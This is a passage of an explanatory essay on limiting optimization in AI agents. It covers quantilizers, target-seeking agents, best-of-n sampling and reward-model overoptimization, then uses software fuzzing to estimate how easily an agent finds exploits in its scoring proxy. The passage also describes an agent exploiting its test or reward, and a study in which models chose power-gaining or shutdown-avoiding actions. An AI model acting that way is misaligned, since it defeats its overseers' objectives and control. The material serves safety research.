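Designers could set a limit on purpose instead of relying on an agent's natural limits. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a *quantilizer*. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, it starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks these actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. The agent that Cross and colleagues recommended works the same way, choosing among the best few percent of its options.

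Taylor proved that a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. The bound holds because the quantilizer takes each action in the top fraction with 1/*q* times its base probability and never takes any other action.

Let *q* be 0.01, so the agent picks from the top 1%. If people take some disastrous action once in a million decisions, the quantilizer takes it at most once in 10,000. If people do an average of $50 of unnoticed damage per decision, the quantilizer averages at most $5,000, even if every damaging action is in the top 1%. The designers don't need to know what the damage is or which actions cause it. Taylor also showed that quantilizing is the best of all methods that limit harm in this way.

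With random plans as its base distribution, a 0.01-quantilizer in the example with 100 settings would choose plans that score about 58, so it is roughly a deliberate version of blind search. Best-of-*n* sampling has a similar guarantee, because *n* draws make any option at most *n* times as likely to appear as a single draw does, and the agent can't pick an option it hasn't drawn. Guided search has no such guarantee, since it reliably ends at the corner, which random draws would practically never produce. It is therefore better to measure how many times more often the agent takes an action than its base distribution would, instead of counting the options it examines. Bits of optimization, counted from the agent's own proposals, express roughly the same thing.

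A stronger guarantee makes the agent worse at hard tasks. On a task where only one plan in a billion works, a 0.01-quantilizer would succeed at most once in ten million attempts. Its designers could lower *q* to one in a billion, but then they would know only that the agent was at most a billion times as harmful as a person.

MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when they make repeated choices. If an agent picks from the top tenth ten times in a row, the expected harm of each choice is at most 10 times that of a choice drawn from the base distribution. But a particular series of ten choices can be 10¹⁰ times as likely as it would be for a person, so the agent is again doing a guided search. Applying *q* to whole series of actions would restore the limit on harm, but in a complicated environment there are far too many series to rank.

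Armstrong saw that a satisficer might hand its task to a maximizer. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer can avoid this if such handoffs are rare in its base distribution. But people now start optimization programs and AI agents every day, so handoffs might not be rare in a distribution copied from their behavior.

The guarantee also leaves out hidden benefits. Suppose 1% of people's actions do hidden damage of 100, another 1% do hidden good of 100, and the rest have no hidden effects. The damage and the good cancel, so people are harmless on average. If the damaging actions happen to be the top 1%, the quantilizer takes only those and does damage of 100 every time, which is much worse than letting a person decide. This is still within the guarantee, because the damage alone averages 1 per human action and the guarantee allows up to 100 times that.

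### Agents that aim for a target

Some researchers want to build agents that don't maximize a score at all. An *aspiration-based* agent tries to make the expected amount of something equal a target. Suppose the target is four apples and the market sells them in packs of three. The agent can buy one pack with probability two-thirds and two packs with probability one-third, which gives it four apples on average.

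For longer tasks, the agent first works out the highest and lowest expected totals that it could reach from each situation. At each step, it picks one action that would lead to slightly less than the target and one that would lead to slightly more. It chooses between them at random, with odds that make the average equal the target, and then sets a new target for the next step. The agent could also achieve any target between the highest and lowest totals on average by choosing at random, with the right odds, between maximizing and minimizing, but that would be a terrible method. An agent told to restore the average global temperature to its level before industrialization might choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

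The attraction of this design is that many policies will hit a moderate target, whereas usually only one, or a few very similar ones, will maximize a score. Designers can therefore favor policies that have predictable results or change little in the agent's surroundings. An agent that aims for an expected four buckets of water also has no reason to flood the workplace to be surer of success, because being surer isn't part of its goal.

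For the same reason, though, the agent would accept a coin toss between an empty cauldron and eight buckets. Its safety therefore depends heavily on the extra criteria, which are still a subject of research. The proof that it hits its target assumes it predicts the results of its actions correctly. A target near the top of the possible range would force it to act almost like a maximizer. The biggest practical obstacle is probably that its proponents want people to write the decision rule by hand and keep it separate from anything the agent learns. This rules out systems in which one large neural network makes the decisions, such as today's language models.

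### Whether anyone can find the breaking point in advance

With either design, somebody has to choose *q* or the target. Ideally, this choice would let the agent optimize only up to the point where the proxy starts to mislead it. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can identify that point in advance.

The agent with 100 hours to divide shows the difficulty, because no one could tell from its smoothly rising proxy score that the true objective was falling. The point where such a fall starts depends on the errors in the proxy, particularly on how common very large errors are compared with very large real gains. To find that point, the designers would need a mathematical description of what they want, and they are using a proxy because they don't have one.

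Training adds errors of its own. A model has a limited size, learns from limited data, and its training stops before it is perfect, so the model doesn't fully satisfy even the objective its developers wrote down. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimization. Developers could stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict the model's size so that it can't improve past a certain point.

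Their argument is about training, which selects among possible models, but the same difficulty arises for an agent that selects among plans with a flawed score. They call the harmful case a plausible default, not a proven outcome, because the mathematical results behind their argument cover only particular families of probability distributions.

People may be able to notice the breaking point when they reach it, even if nobody can calculate it beforehand. Developers can increase optimization a little at a time, ask people to judge the results, and stop when the judgments get worse while the proxy keeps improving. A manager would surely notice if one of two tasks were getting only 10 of the 100 hours. This works if people can recognize a bad result and undo it. Maier and colleagues are mainly worried about AI systems that escape human control, where people may be unable to do either. But their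 remedy has a similar problem, since nobody can tell whether a safety margin is wide enough without some idea of where the danger begins.

A quantilizer partly avoids this problem, because its guarantee holds wherever the breaking point is. Its designers instead need to know how much harm the base distribution does. If that distribution consists of things people already do, the designers can estimate that harm from experience, although rare disasters may be missing from the record.

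## How far a limited number of samples reaches into the tail of a proxy

The designers of a quantilizer choose how far up the ranking of options their agent may go, whereas in best-of-*n* sampling this depends on the number of samples. Because the samples are independent draws from the same distribution, researchers can calculate how extreme the winner is likely to be. They can also check these calculations against real proxies, because developers who use this method with language models score the answers with a *reward model*, a second neural network usually trained on people's judgments.

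### Where the best of *n* samples lands

Suppose someone ranks everything an agent might propose by its proxy score and gives each option a quantile *u* between 0 and 1, so that an option at 0.99 scores higher than 99% of proposals. The best of *n* draws lands below *u* only if all *n* draws do, which has probability *u*ⁿ. The density of the winner's quantile is the derivative of this:

*n* × *u*ⁿ⁻¹

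The chance that the best of n samples comes from the top 1% of answers by proxy score is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for 10 samples, 47% for 64 and 95% for 300. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that developers usually grade reward models by averages over all answers, most of which best-of-64 would almost never pick. A flaw in how the reward model scores the top 1% barely changes such an average, but it affects about half of best-of-64's picks.

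These percentages are the same for every proxy because they depend only on how the options rank. The winner's lead in score over an ordinary option, however, depends on the shape of the distribution. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of *n* is roughly √(2 ln *n*) standard deviations above the mean. The table compares this rule with the true average for normal scores, and with two distributions from earlier examples: scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and scores where one option in 100 is above 10, one in 10,000 is above 100, and so on.

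| Samples | √(2 ln *n*) | Average best score, normal | Average best score, even spread | Average best score, no upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.03 | 2.51 | 0.990 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 4.29 | 3.85 | 0.9999 | 177 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.26 | 4.86 | 0.999999 | 1,772 |

The square-root rule is somewhat too high at these sizes. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) uses a more accurate version that subtracts (ln ln *n* + ln 4π) / (2√(2 ln *n*)). For 100 samples it gives 2.37, which is close to the most likely value of the maximum. The average maximum is a little higher because the maximum is sometimes far above its usual value.

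The three distributions in the table represent the three families of *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Its central theorem is that if the maximum of *n* draws settles into a fixed shape as *n* grows, after suitable shifting and rescaling, that shape is one of three:

- **Weibull**, for many scores with an upper limit, such as an even spread. The maximum creeps toward the limit.
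- **Gumbel**, for scores like the normal, whose extreme values become rare at least about exponentially fast. The maximum grows without limit, but very slowly.
- **Fréchet**, for scores whose extreme values become rare only as a power of the score. The maximum grows as a power of *n*.

The Gumbel family is broader than the light-tailed distributions. It also includes the log-normal distribution, which has a heavy tail.

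Height has light tails, so the tallest of a million men is only about a fifth taller than average, whereas the richest person in a million can own a thousand times the average wealth. If an AI system's options had proxy scores distributed like heights, going from 100 samples to a million would take 10,000 times the work and raise the expected best score by 2.35 standard deviations. Under the reservation rule from the earlier search examples, a rational agent facing normally distributed scores should look at about 70 options on average if each look subtracts a penalty of 0.005 standard deviations from its payoff, and about 5,000 if the penalty is 0.00005. Making the penalty for thinking 100 times smaller therefore multiplies the search by about 70, compared with 10 for the even spread and 10,000 for the distribution with no upper limit.

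### Whether a high score still means a good option

An option can have a high proxy score because it is good or because its score is wrong. To see which is more likely, suppose half of an agent's options are worth 1 and half are worth 0, and the proxy score is the true value plus a random error. The table gives the probability that an option with a given score is worth 1 under three error distributions: a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails, and a Student *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails.

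| Proxy score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student *t* errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

With normal errors, a score of 4 is strong evidence that the option is good, because an error of 3 is about 33 times as common as an error of 4. With Student *t* errors, an error of 99 is almost as common as an error of 100, so a score of 100 is hardly any evidence that the option is good, and picking it is little better than picking at random.

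Gui and colleagues prove that this pattern is general when true values have an upper and a lower limit and the errors don't depend on them. As *n* grows, the average quality of the winner approaches the best possible value with normal errors, returns to the average of all options with heavy-tailed errors, and levels off between the two with Laplace errors. The fall under heavy-tailed errors can be very slow. In simulations with up to 512 samples, quality had started to fall for Student *t* errors with six or fewer degrees of freedom but was still rising with 30, although in theory it eventually falls there too.

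*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the case where true quality has no upper limit. In one of its models, an agent accepts only options whose proxy score is above a threshold. If the errors in the score are independent of quality and have light enough tails, raising the threshold raises average quality without limit. If the errors have heavy tails and the tail of true quality is sufficiently lighter, average quality falls back to that of an option picked at random. Kwa and colleagues note that this model could describe a satisficer that picks randomly among acceptable actions. In the heavy-tailed case, a satisficer with a very high standard gains nothing on average from its extra searching.

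Catastrophic Goodhart in this sense leaves the agent with options of average quality, which is milder than what Yudkowsky feared, since a flooded workplace is much worse than average. For an extreme search to do worse than a random choice, the large errors have to fall mostly on bad options. Gui and colleagues give a simple case in which the errors are normally distributed but vary most for the options with the lowest true value. Nearly all the options with very high scores then come from that group, so best-of-*n* tends toward the worst options available as *n* grows. In one of their simulations, quality fell with more samples even though the proxy ranked pairs of options correctly 83% of the time.

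The edge instantiation argument depends on a link of this kind between high scores and low value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot scored higher *because* it took resources away from whatever the proxy left out, so the same actions produced its gains and the damage. Independent errors don't create such a link, however heavy their tails, so anyone using the argument has to show that the proxy has one. Light-tailed errors justify rejecting the argument only if the link has also been ruled out.

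Kwa and colleagues give an example of a proxy that looks unbiased but fails at high scores, which makes the failure easy to miss. True quality follows a normal distribution with mean zero. The proxy is exactly right about very good and very bad options but makes random errors about those within one standard deviation of the average. These errors have light tails and average to zero at every level of quality. But at high enough scores, nearly every option is a mediocre one with a large positive error, so average quality approaches zero, the same as picking at random.

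### Staying close to ordinary behavior

Developers who train language models on reward-model scores usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, measured by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For each answer the new model might give, they take the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer is now than before, and then average these logarithms over the new model's answers. For best-of-*n* sampling, the KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 3.2 for 64 samples. Reaching 10 requires about 60,000 samples.

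Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty doesn't limit exploitation if the original model's scores have heavy tails, even though it seems to keep an agent among familiar plans. In the example where scores have no upper limit, one answer in a million scores above 1,000. If training raises the chance of such an answer to one in 1,000, the average score rises by about 2, and the KL divergence is only about 0.006. The divergence is smaller still if training favors rarer, higher scores. One answer in a trillion scores above a million, and raising that chance to one in a million also adds about 2 to the average score, for a KL divergence of about 0.00001. In the limit, the new model's average score can be arbitrarily high while the KL divergence goes to zero and the model's true quality stays the same.

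The KL divergence misses this because it is an average, and the trained model gives extreme answers very rarely. Quantilizers and best-of-*n* sampling instead limit how many times more likely any single answer can become. The two changes in the example make an extreme answer 1,000 times and a million times more likely, so either a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 or best-of-64 sampling would rule out both.

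Kwa and colleagues also say that their proof shows only that such a policy exists. Training might instead lead to a model that gets high scores by being better, and developers could prevent the problem by using a reward with light tails or an upper limit. But a limit can distort the goal. A stock-trading agent whose reward stops changing beyond a certain gain or loss has no incentive to seek larger gains or avoid larger losses.

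### Right answers against wrong answers

For questions with a definite answer, Yano and colleagues analyze best-of-*n* by comparing the highest-scoring right answer with the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the reward model's scores for right and wrong answers each follow a normal distribution, and right answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores are more spread out. With a few samples, the higher mean usually matters more, but with many, the wider spread does, and the accuracy of best-of-*n* eventually falls toward zero.

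To estimate when wrong answers catch up, Yano and colleagues set the two maxima equal:

μ₁ + σ₁√(2 ln *n*) = μ₂ + σ₂√(2 ln *n*)

Solving for *n* gives

*n* = exp( (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²) )

If right answers score 1 higher on average but wrong answers have a spread 0.3 larger, the best wrong score catches up with the best right score at about 260 samples. If the spread is 0.2 larger, this happens at about 270,000 samples, and if it is 0.1 larger, at about 5 × 10²¹. Halving the difference in spread quadruples the exponent of the number of samples, so two proxies that look almost the same in a small test can fail at very different numbers of samples.

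The formula is only a rough guide, because the square-root rule overestimates the average maximum. In the first case, if right answers have a spread of 1, the average maxima actually become equal at about 1,400 answers of each kind. But accuracy starts to fall before that, and in simulations with normal scores, Yano and colleagues found that the formula came close to the number of samples at which accuracy peaked.

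They also collected scores for real answers to problems in mathematics, formal proof and programming. Six reward models scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. In about 71% of cases, right answers had a higher mean score than wrong answers but a narrower spread, so the theory predicts that accuracy will eventually fall as the number of samples grows. Yet overall accuracy kept rising. With one reward model, it rose from 33.5% at 32 samples to 39.5% at 8,192.

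These two results are compatible because the theory allows the fall to come very late. The following table applies the formula to their summary figures for that reward model on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Problems and answering model | Mean score, right and wrong | Standard deviation, right and wrong | Samples before wrong answers catch up |
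|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 6.4 and 2.5 | 1.5 and 2.7 | about 100 |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 8.3 and 4.7 | 2.7 and 3.5 | tens of thousands |
| MATH, Pythia-12B | −0.8 and −5.2 | 4.4 and 4.5 | practically never |

Most of the score distributions have a shorter upper tail than a normal distribution, so the estimates may be too low. But the same proxy is at risk after 100 samples on one set of problems and safe on another at any feasible number of samples.

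On the problems where more samples did lower accuracy, the drop was large. With the smallest reward model, accuracy on these problems stayed at about 16% up to 512 samples and then fell below 4% at 8,192. The overall average didn't show this drop because accuracy on the other problems rose.

### What experiments on reward models found

In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton ran early experiments on this problem, which they called reward model overoptimization. People are too slow and expensive to judge millions of answers, so the researchers used one fixed reward model, the "gold" model, to stand in for the true objective. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, then optimized against them. As optimization moved the answers further from those of the original language model, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Because the gold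 standard was itself a model, the curves show what happens when one network imperfectly imitates another. It is less certain that people's real preferences would produce the same curves.

This finding doesn't fit well with the theory of light tails, which predicts that more optimization should keep improving the results if errors have light tails and are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues tested two public reward models by scoring 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the words and word fragments that language models read and write) and, for the larger model, 16,000 texts written by a language model. The scores of the written texts looked approximately normal, and only one of the random-token tests was ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent of quality, and that answers which score well by mistake tend to have features people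 dislike. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models, which Gao and his co-authors used, might have had heavier tails.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, repeated the design with gold and proxy models for methods that select among samples, including best-of-*n*. They trained proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs of answers, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs, and used each proxy to score 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs the true reward rose and then fell as *n* grew. In others, selecting by the proxy lowered the true reward from the start, so the best choice was not to optimize at all.

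They also made a deliberately flawed proxy. It matched the true reward exactly, except among the highest-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. Even when the flaw affected only the top 5% of 60,000 answers, a selection rule that favors high scores without always taking the highest beat best-of-*n* by about 10% from around 50 samples onward. That is roughly what the quantile formula predicts, since the best of 50 samples comes from the top 5% about 92% of the time.

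Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that the true reward under best-of-*n* either moves in one direction as *n* grows or turns exactly once. If so, developers could stop increasing *n* at the first sign of a decline. But the theorem seems too strong. Suppose options below the 90th percentile of the proxy are bad, those between the 90th and 99th are good, those between the 99th and 99.99th are bad, and those above that are good. The chance of picking a good option is 9% with one sample, 70% with 20, 10% with 1,000 and almost 100% with 100,000. Gui and colleagues prove a weaker theorem that allows more than one turn. They plot the average true quality of options against their proxy quantile, and show that the best-of-*n* curve can't have more turns than that plot. If average quality never falls as the proxy score rises, taking more samples never lowers the expected true quality.

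Their own tests, from October 2026, used public data to look for proxies that fail in this way. The data had 32 answers to each question from four language models, on five sets of questions covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. Testing 13 reward models on each set gave 65 combinations. Answers in the top eighth of scores did worse than the average answer in only six combinations, all in programming. In four of the six, taking fewer samples made a statistically clear improvement. With a model called Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at 2 samples and was 5.9 percentage points lower at 32. With the other three, picking the highest-scoring program was worse than picking one at random, by 7.6 to 17.1 points at 32 samples.

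The three worse-than-random results include a Starling model with 7 billion parameters, like the one whose scores had looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues. Light tails in the scores were evidently not enough to prevent this failure on programs. The results also don't fit a proxy that works well until it is optimized too hard, because choosing between just two samples already did worse than choosing at random.

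Gui and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment, in which a language model wrote 256 answers to each problem and four reward models scored them. The only clear failure came when they gave a reward model called Tulu the answers to competition problems without the questions. Accuracy peaked at 4 samples and was 6 percentage points lower at 256. The failure disappeared when they kept the usual format and only masked the question, so the change in format probably contributed to it.

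Gui and colleagues found that actual declines in quality were rare within 32 samples. Yano and colleagues, who had 10,000 answers to look at, counted the cases where the theory predicts an eventual decline, which came to 71%. These results measure different things, and a proxy that starts to fail at 500 samples would look fine in the first study but not in the second. Both studies used existing sets of questions with checkable answers, so they provide little evidence about open-ended tasks where nobody can check the result.

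Both groups, and Khalaf and colleagues, also used their analysis to develop ways of deciding when to stop sampling, which addresses Maier and colleagues' doubt about finding the breaking point in advance. Yano and colleagues fit two normal curves to the scores seen so far and treat the one with the higher mean as the right answers. They stop if the wrong-answer curve is more spread out and the formula predicts that wrong answers have caught up. On the problems where best-of-8,192 had fallen below 4%, this raised accuracy to about 8% and used about 28% fewer samples. Overall accuracy stayed about the same. Gui and colleagues choose a maximum number of samples from one half of the data and test it on the other half. In the six bad combinations, this gained 9 percentage points over always taking the best of 32. People can therefore locate the breaking point approximately, at least where they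 have samples to study. The methods of Gui and colleagues and Khalaf and colleagues also need a reliable measure of true quality for some of those samples, which designers of more ambitious systems may not have.

### Flaws too rare for a test to reveal

The breaking point is much harder to find when it comes from a small part of the option space. Gui and colleagues imagine two proxies that are equally good except among the top fraction *d* of options. Best-of-*n* can give different results for the two only if its winner comes from that fraction, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ, or about *n* × *d* when this is small. If *d* is one in 10,000, the probability is 0.3% with 32 samples, 10% with 1,000 and 63% with 10,000. The flaw is therefore unlikely to show up until *n* is near 1/*d*. They conclude that a finite set of answers cannot be used to prove that a proxy is safe for sample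 sizes larger than the set. Yudkowsky's worry about context change is similar, since a later version may draw enough samples to reach the flaw.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from a small test. Normally a tester asks a model, say, 1,000 questions and records whether any answer was harmful. If none was, the result doesn't show how close the model came to failing. Jones and colleagues instead estimate, for each question, the probability that the model gives the harmful answer, even when that probability is tiny. They then study how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of questions increases.

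The method relies on the Gumbel family of distributions. It gives each question a score, −ln(−ln *p*), where *p* is the question's probability of producing a harmful answer. It then takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line between the score and the logarithm of how rare a score that high is. Extending the line gives a forecast for larger numbers of questions. For example, suppose the top one in 100 questions has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and the top one in 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. The logarithm of the probability has shrunk in magnitude by a third, from −13.8 to −9.2. If it shrinks by another third with every further factor of ten, the forecast is about one in 460 for the worst of 10,000 questions and one in 60 for the worst of 100,000. The 1,000 test questions would probably not have produced a single harmful answer.

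In the main experiments, a language model wrote up to 100,000 questions asking for instructions for making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 questions, Jones and colleagues forecast the probability that the riskiest question among 10,000 to 90,000 would elicit such instructions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, whereas a simpler method that fitted a distribution to all the questions was too low 72% of the time. When they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. However, the average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off.

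In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled many answers to each question and counted how many contained a key piece of the dangerous instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest question would get such an answer more than half the time. The researchers also wrote 100,000 descriptions of an assistant's job, such as giving medical advice, and tested whether any would lead a model to choose an action that gained it power or kept it from being shut down. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. This test used multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently in a real task.

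These results weaken the claim that safe behavior in a small test provides almost no evidence about rare failures. The earlier calculation, in which 1,000 clean tasks lowered the chance of a flawed proxy only from 50% to 49.75%, assumed that testers could see only whether each task failed. Testers who can also measure near misses learn much more.

The forecasts work only if the rare cases continue the trend of the less rare ones. In Gui and colleagues' example, the two proxies match exactly below the top ten-thousandth, so a line fitted to the ordinary cases would give the same forecast for both. It is unclear whether real exploits resemble this. A model that is slightly too willing to answer dangerous questions probably gets gradually worse as the questions become more cunning, but a program that hits an unnoticed bug in the scoring software may have no near misses. Jones and colleagues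 tested extrapolations of at most three orders of magnitude and kept the source of the questions the same. Deployed models handle billions of queries a day from people who may change their approach when a question fails.

### Samples that depend on one another

The best-of-*n* formulas give some support to critics of edge instantiation, since the top 1% of a narrow proposal distribution may still consist of ordinary plans. Kwa and colleagues ran an automated search for token sequences that one reward model scored highly. The language model would practically never write the best one found. Training it to write that sequence just 1% of the time would have meant a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. The same divergence would be enough to choose only from the top one in 600,000 of the model's ordinary answers.

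These formulas assume independent samples, and a real agent's search can fall short of their results or exceed them. A language model that answers the same question 64 times may repeat a few approaches with small changes, so it explores less than 64 independent samples would. A guided search builds on its earlier results, so the formulas for the normal distribution don't limit how extreme its choice will be.

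Small risks add up over many decisions with best-of-*n*, as they do with satisficing. If one proposal in a million is an exploit that always gets the highest score, a test of best-of-64 on 1,000 tasks would probably not reveal an exploit, but a system that made a billion such decisions would pick one about 64,000 times.

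## What software fuzzing shows about finding edge cases cheaply

The calculations so far have assumed how common exploits are, whether one plan in a hundred or one in a million. Software testers have measured something similar. Since the late 1980s, they have fed programs large numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watched for crashes, a method called *fuzzing*. A crash usually means that the programmers hadn't provided for that input. A basic fuzzer searches crudely, with no information about what the program is for. If it often finds such inputs anyway, a limited search protects against exploits less than the critics of edge instantiation suggest.

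### Random characters and Unix utilities

In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) trace the idea to a stormy night when one of them was working from home over a phone line. The rain added stray characters to his typing. He was used to that, but he didn't expect them to crash the basic programs he was using.

The three researchers wrote a program that produces streams of 1,000 to 100,000 random characters and fed its output to 88 standard utilities, such as text editors, compilers and mail programs, on several versions of Unix. They counted a utility as faulty only if it crashed or stopped responding, and ignored wrong output. Between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities failed on each version, although some versions had been commercially tested.

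*The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (Miller, Zhang and Heymann, 2020) repeated the test on three modern systems and compared the results with earlier rounds.

| Year | System | Share of utilities that crashed or hung |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Six versions of Unix | 24.5% to 33.3% |
| 1995 | Linux | 9% |
| 2006 | MacOS | 7% |
| 2020 | Linux | 12% |
| 2020 | MacOS | 16% |
| 2020 | FreeBSD | 19% |

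The programs may not have become worse. The 2020 tests used inputs of up to about 100 million characters, and nine utilities failed only on inputs larger than any in the earlier studies. But five utilities that had failed in an earlier study failed again in 2020, each for a different reason than before, so thirty years of warnings evidently didn't remove the problem. Yudkowsky expects something similar when designers patch an objective, because banning one extreme moves the maximum to another.

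People had used these utilities every day for years, so their ordinary behavior was well tested. That record provided little evidence about how they would handle unusual inputs or operating conditions. In *Fuzz Revisited* (1995), Miller, Koski and colleagues simulated a computer that had run out of memory and could crash almost half of the programs they tested this way.

A 1995 fuzzing study gives a reason to doubt that a narrow range of proposals keeps an agent safe. The researchers tested programs that communicate through messages in a fixed format. Most messages of pure noise reached only the code that handles the format. Random messages that were more like valid ones reached deeper into the programs and exposed more bugs. An almost ordinary input can therefore be more likely to expose a flaw than a bizarre one. If an agent's proxy is like these programs, keeping the agent's plans close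 to familiar ones could make exploits easier to find, because the plans would at least be good enough to get a score.

### Keeping whatever reaches new code

Pure random input is a blind search, and it soon runs out of easy discoveries. Most modern fuzzers are guided. The best known is American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which developers now continue as AFL++. Before testing a program, the user adds code that records which parts of it run. The fuzzer then repeats a simple loop, which AFL++'s *Afl Fuzz Approach* sets out in more detail:

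1. Take an input from a queue, which at first contains only the user's examples.
2. Change it at random, for instance by flipping a few bits or deleting a section.
3. Run the program on the changed input.
4. If the program crashes, save the input for the programmers. If the program does something new, such as going from one block of code to another for the first time, add the input to the queue.
5. Go back to the first step.

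Suppose a program accepts a file only if its first ten bytes have particular values, and it checks them one at a time. Each byte has 256 possible values, so a blind fuzzer would need about 10²⁴ random files to get all ten right. A guided fuzzer gets the first byte right after about 256 tries. The program then checks the second byte, which is new behavior, so the fuzzer keeps that file and works on the second byte. Even if it wastes nine-tenths of its tries on other parts of the file, it needs only about 26,000 in total.

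*Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (Zalewski, 2014) describes a test of AFL, a fuzzer Zalewski wrote, on a program that reads JPEG images. AFL contained no information about image formats, and its only starting input was a text file containing the word "hello". After about six hours on an eight-core computer and several hundred million runs, it produced a valid image, a blank gray strip 3 pixels wide and 784 pixels tall. Starting from that strip, it quickly produced more interesting pictures.

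The older notes in AFL++'s *Technical Details* compare several methods on a program called GNU patch, starting from a meaningless text file.

| Method | Blocks of code reached |
|---|---|
| Starting file alone | 156 |
| Blind changes, one round | 182 |
| Blind changes, about as many rounds as the guided methods | 228 |
| Keep inputs that reach new blocks | 855 |
| Keep inputs that make new jumps between blocks | 1,452 |
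| Full AFL, which also counts how often each jump happens | 1,765 |

A separate experiment with simpler changes started from a valid file instead. Blind changes reached 1,101 blocks and AFL reached 1,452, a much smaller gap. Good examples can therefore partly replace guidance. A language model has learned from an enormous number of good examples, so even its unguided attempts may reach deep into a program.

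Some earlier guided fuzzers kept only the single input that covered the most code and tried to improve it. In the AFL tests, this greedy method did little better than blind fuzzing. Keeping many different partial successes helped, including some that led nowhere for a while.

Some exploits give no reward until they are complete. Crashes are similar, since a program doesn't partly crash as an input gets closer to triggering a flaw. Guided fuzzers get around this by following signs of new program behavior instead. An AI agent that can read error messages or the code of its own test has similar signals, and could make progress toward an exploit while its score stayed flat.

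AFL sometimes gets no signal to guide its search. In Zalewski's example, a program compares a whole phrase with a secret one in a single step, so no wrong guess produces new behavior and AFL does no better than a blind search. For the same reason, he expected AFL to have trouble producing some other kinds of image file from "hello" and to need a better starting file.

### The cost of the next flaw

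Google has run fuzzers continuously on open-source software since 2016 through a service called OSS-Fuzz. Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017), in *OSS-Fuzz*, reported after five months that the service was processing 10 trillion inputs a day for 47 projects and had found over 1,000 bugs. Even if it had run at that rate from the start, it would have used at most about 1.5 trillion inputs per bug. The 1989 tests needed very few inputs because nobody had tested the utilities this way before.

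OSS-Fuzz has found tens of thousands of bugs since 2016, according to *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026). In August 2023 its totals were 10,000 vulnerabilities and 36,000 bugs, according to the project's description on Ecosyste.ms. A May 2025 count, repeated in *OSS-Fuzz Delivers Continuous Fuzzing for 1,000+ OSS Projects*, was over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects. Programmers keep adding code and testers keep pointing fuzzers at new parts of it, so this growth doesn't mean that further flaws are easy to find in any one program.

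Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, measured how much more computing power testers need to find more flaws. They ran two popular guided fuzzers on almost 300 programs, using more than four years of computing time. A fuzzer with twice as many machines finds the same flaws in half the time. But to find more flaws in the same time, testers have to keep doubling the machines, and each doubling adds only about the same number of flaws as the last.

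Their explanation uses a simple model of blind fuzzing. If flaw *i* has probability *pᵢ* of showing up on any one input, the expected number of flaws found after *n* inputs is the sum over all flaws of

1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ

Suppose a program has one flaw that shows up once in 1,000 inputs, another once in 10,000, another once in 100,000, and so on. The formula gives about 3.7 flaws after a million inputs, 4.7 after ten million and 5.7 after a hundred million, so finding each extra flaw takes ten times as many inputs in total. In the data, fuzzers didn't find most of the flaws after about the same number of inputs, as they would have if all the flaws were equally rare.

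Böhme and Falk imagine that Google finds nothing new in a month with 25,000 machines, then uses 2.5 million for a month and finds five critical bugs. Once Google has fixed those, an attacker running the same fuzzer on 250 million machines for a month would find at most five more. They estimated the effect of adding machines by shortening the recorded times of smaller runs, rather than by running searches of that size. This assumes that the machines share every discovery instantly, so real searches would probably need more computing.

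This is good evidence for the critics' claim that a sensible agent stops early. In the example, the expected number of new flaws per extra input is inversely proportional to the number of inputs already tried. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, it is worth trying ten times as many inputs, but this finds only one more flaw. A developer who had already fixed the common errors in a proxy could expect an agent with a modest search to find very few of the remaining ones.

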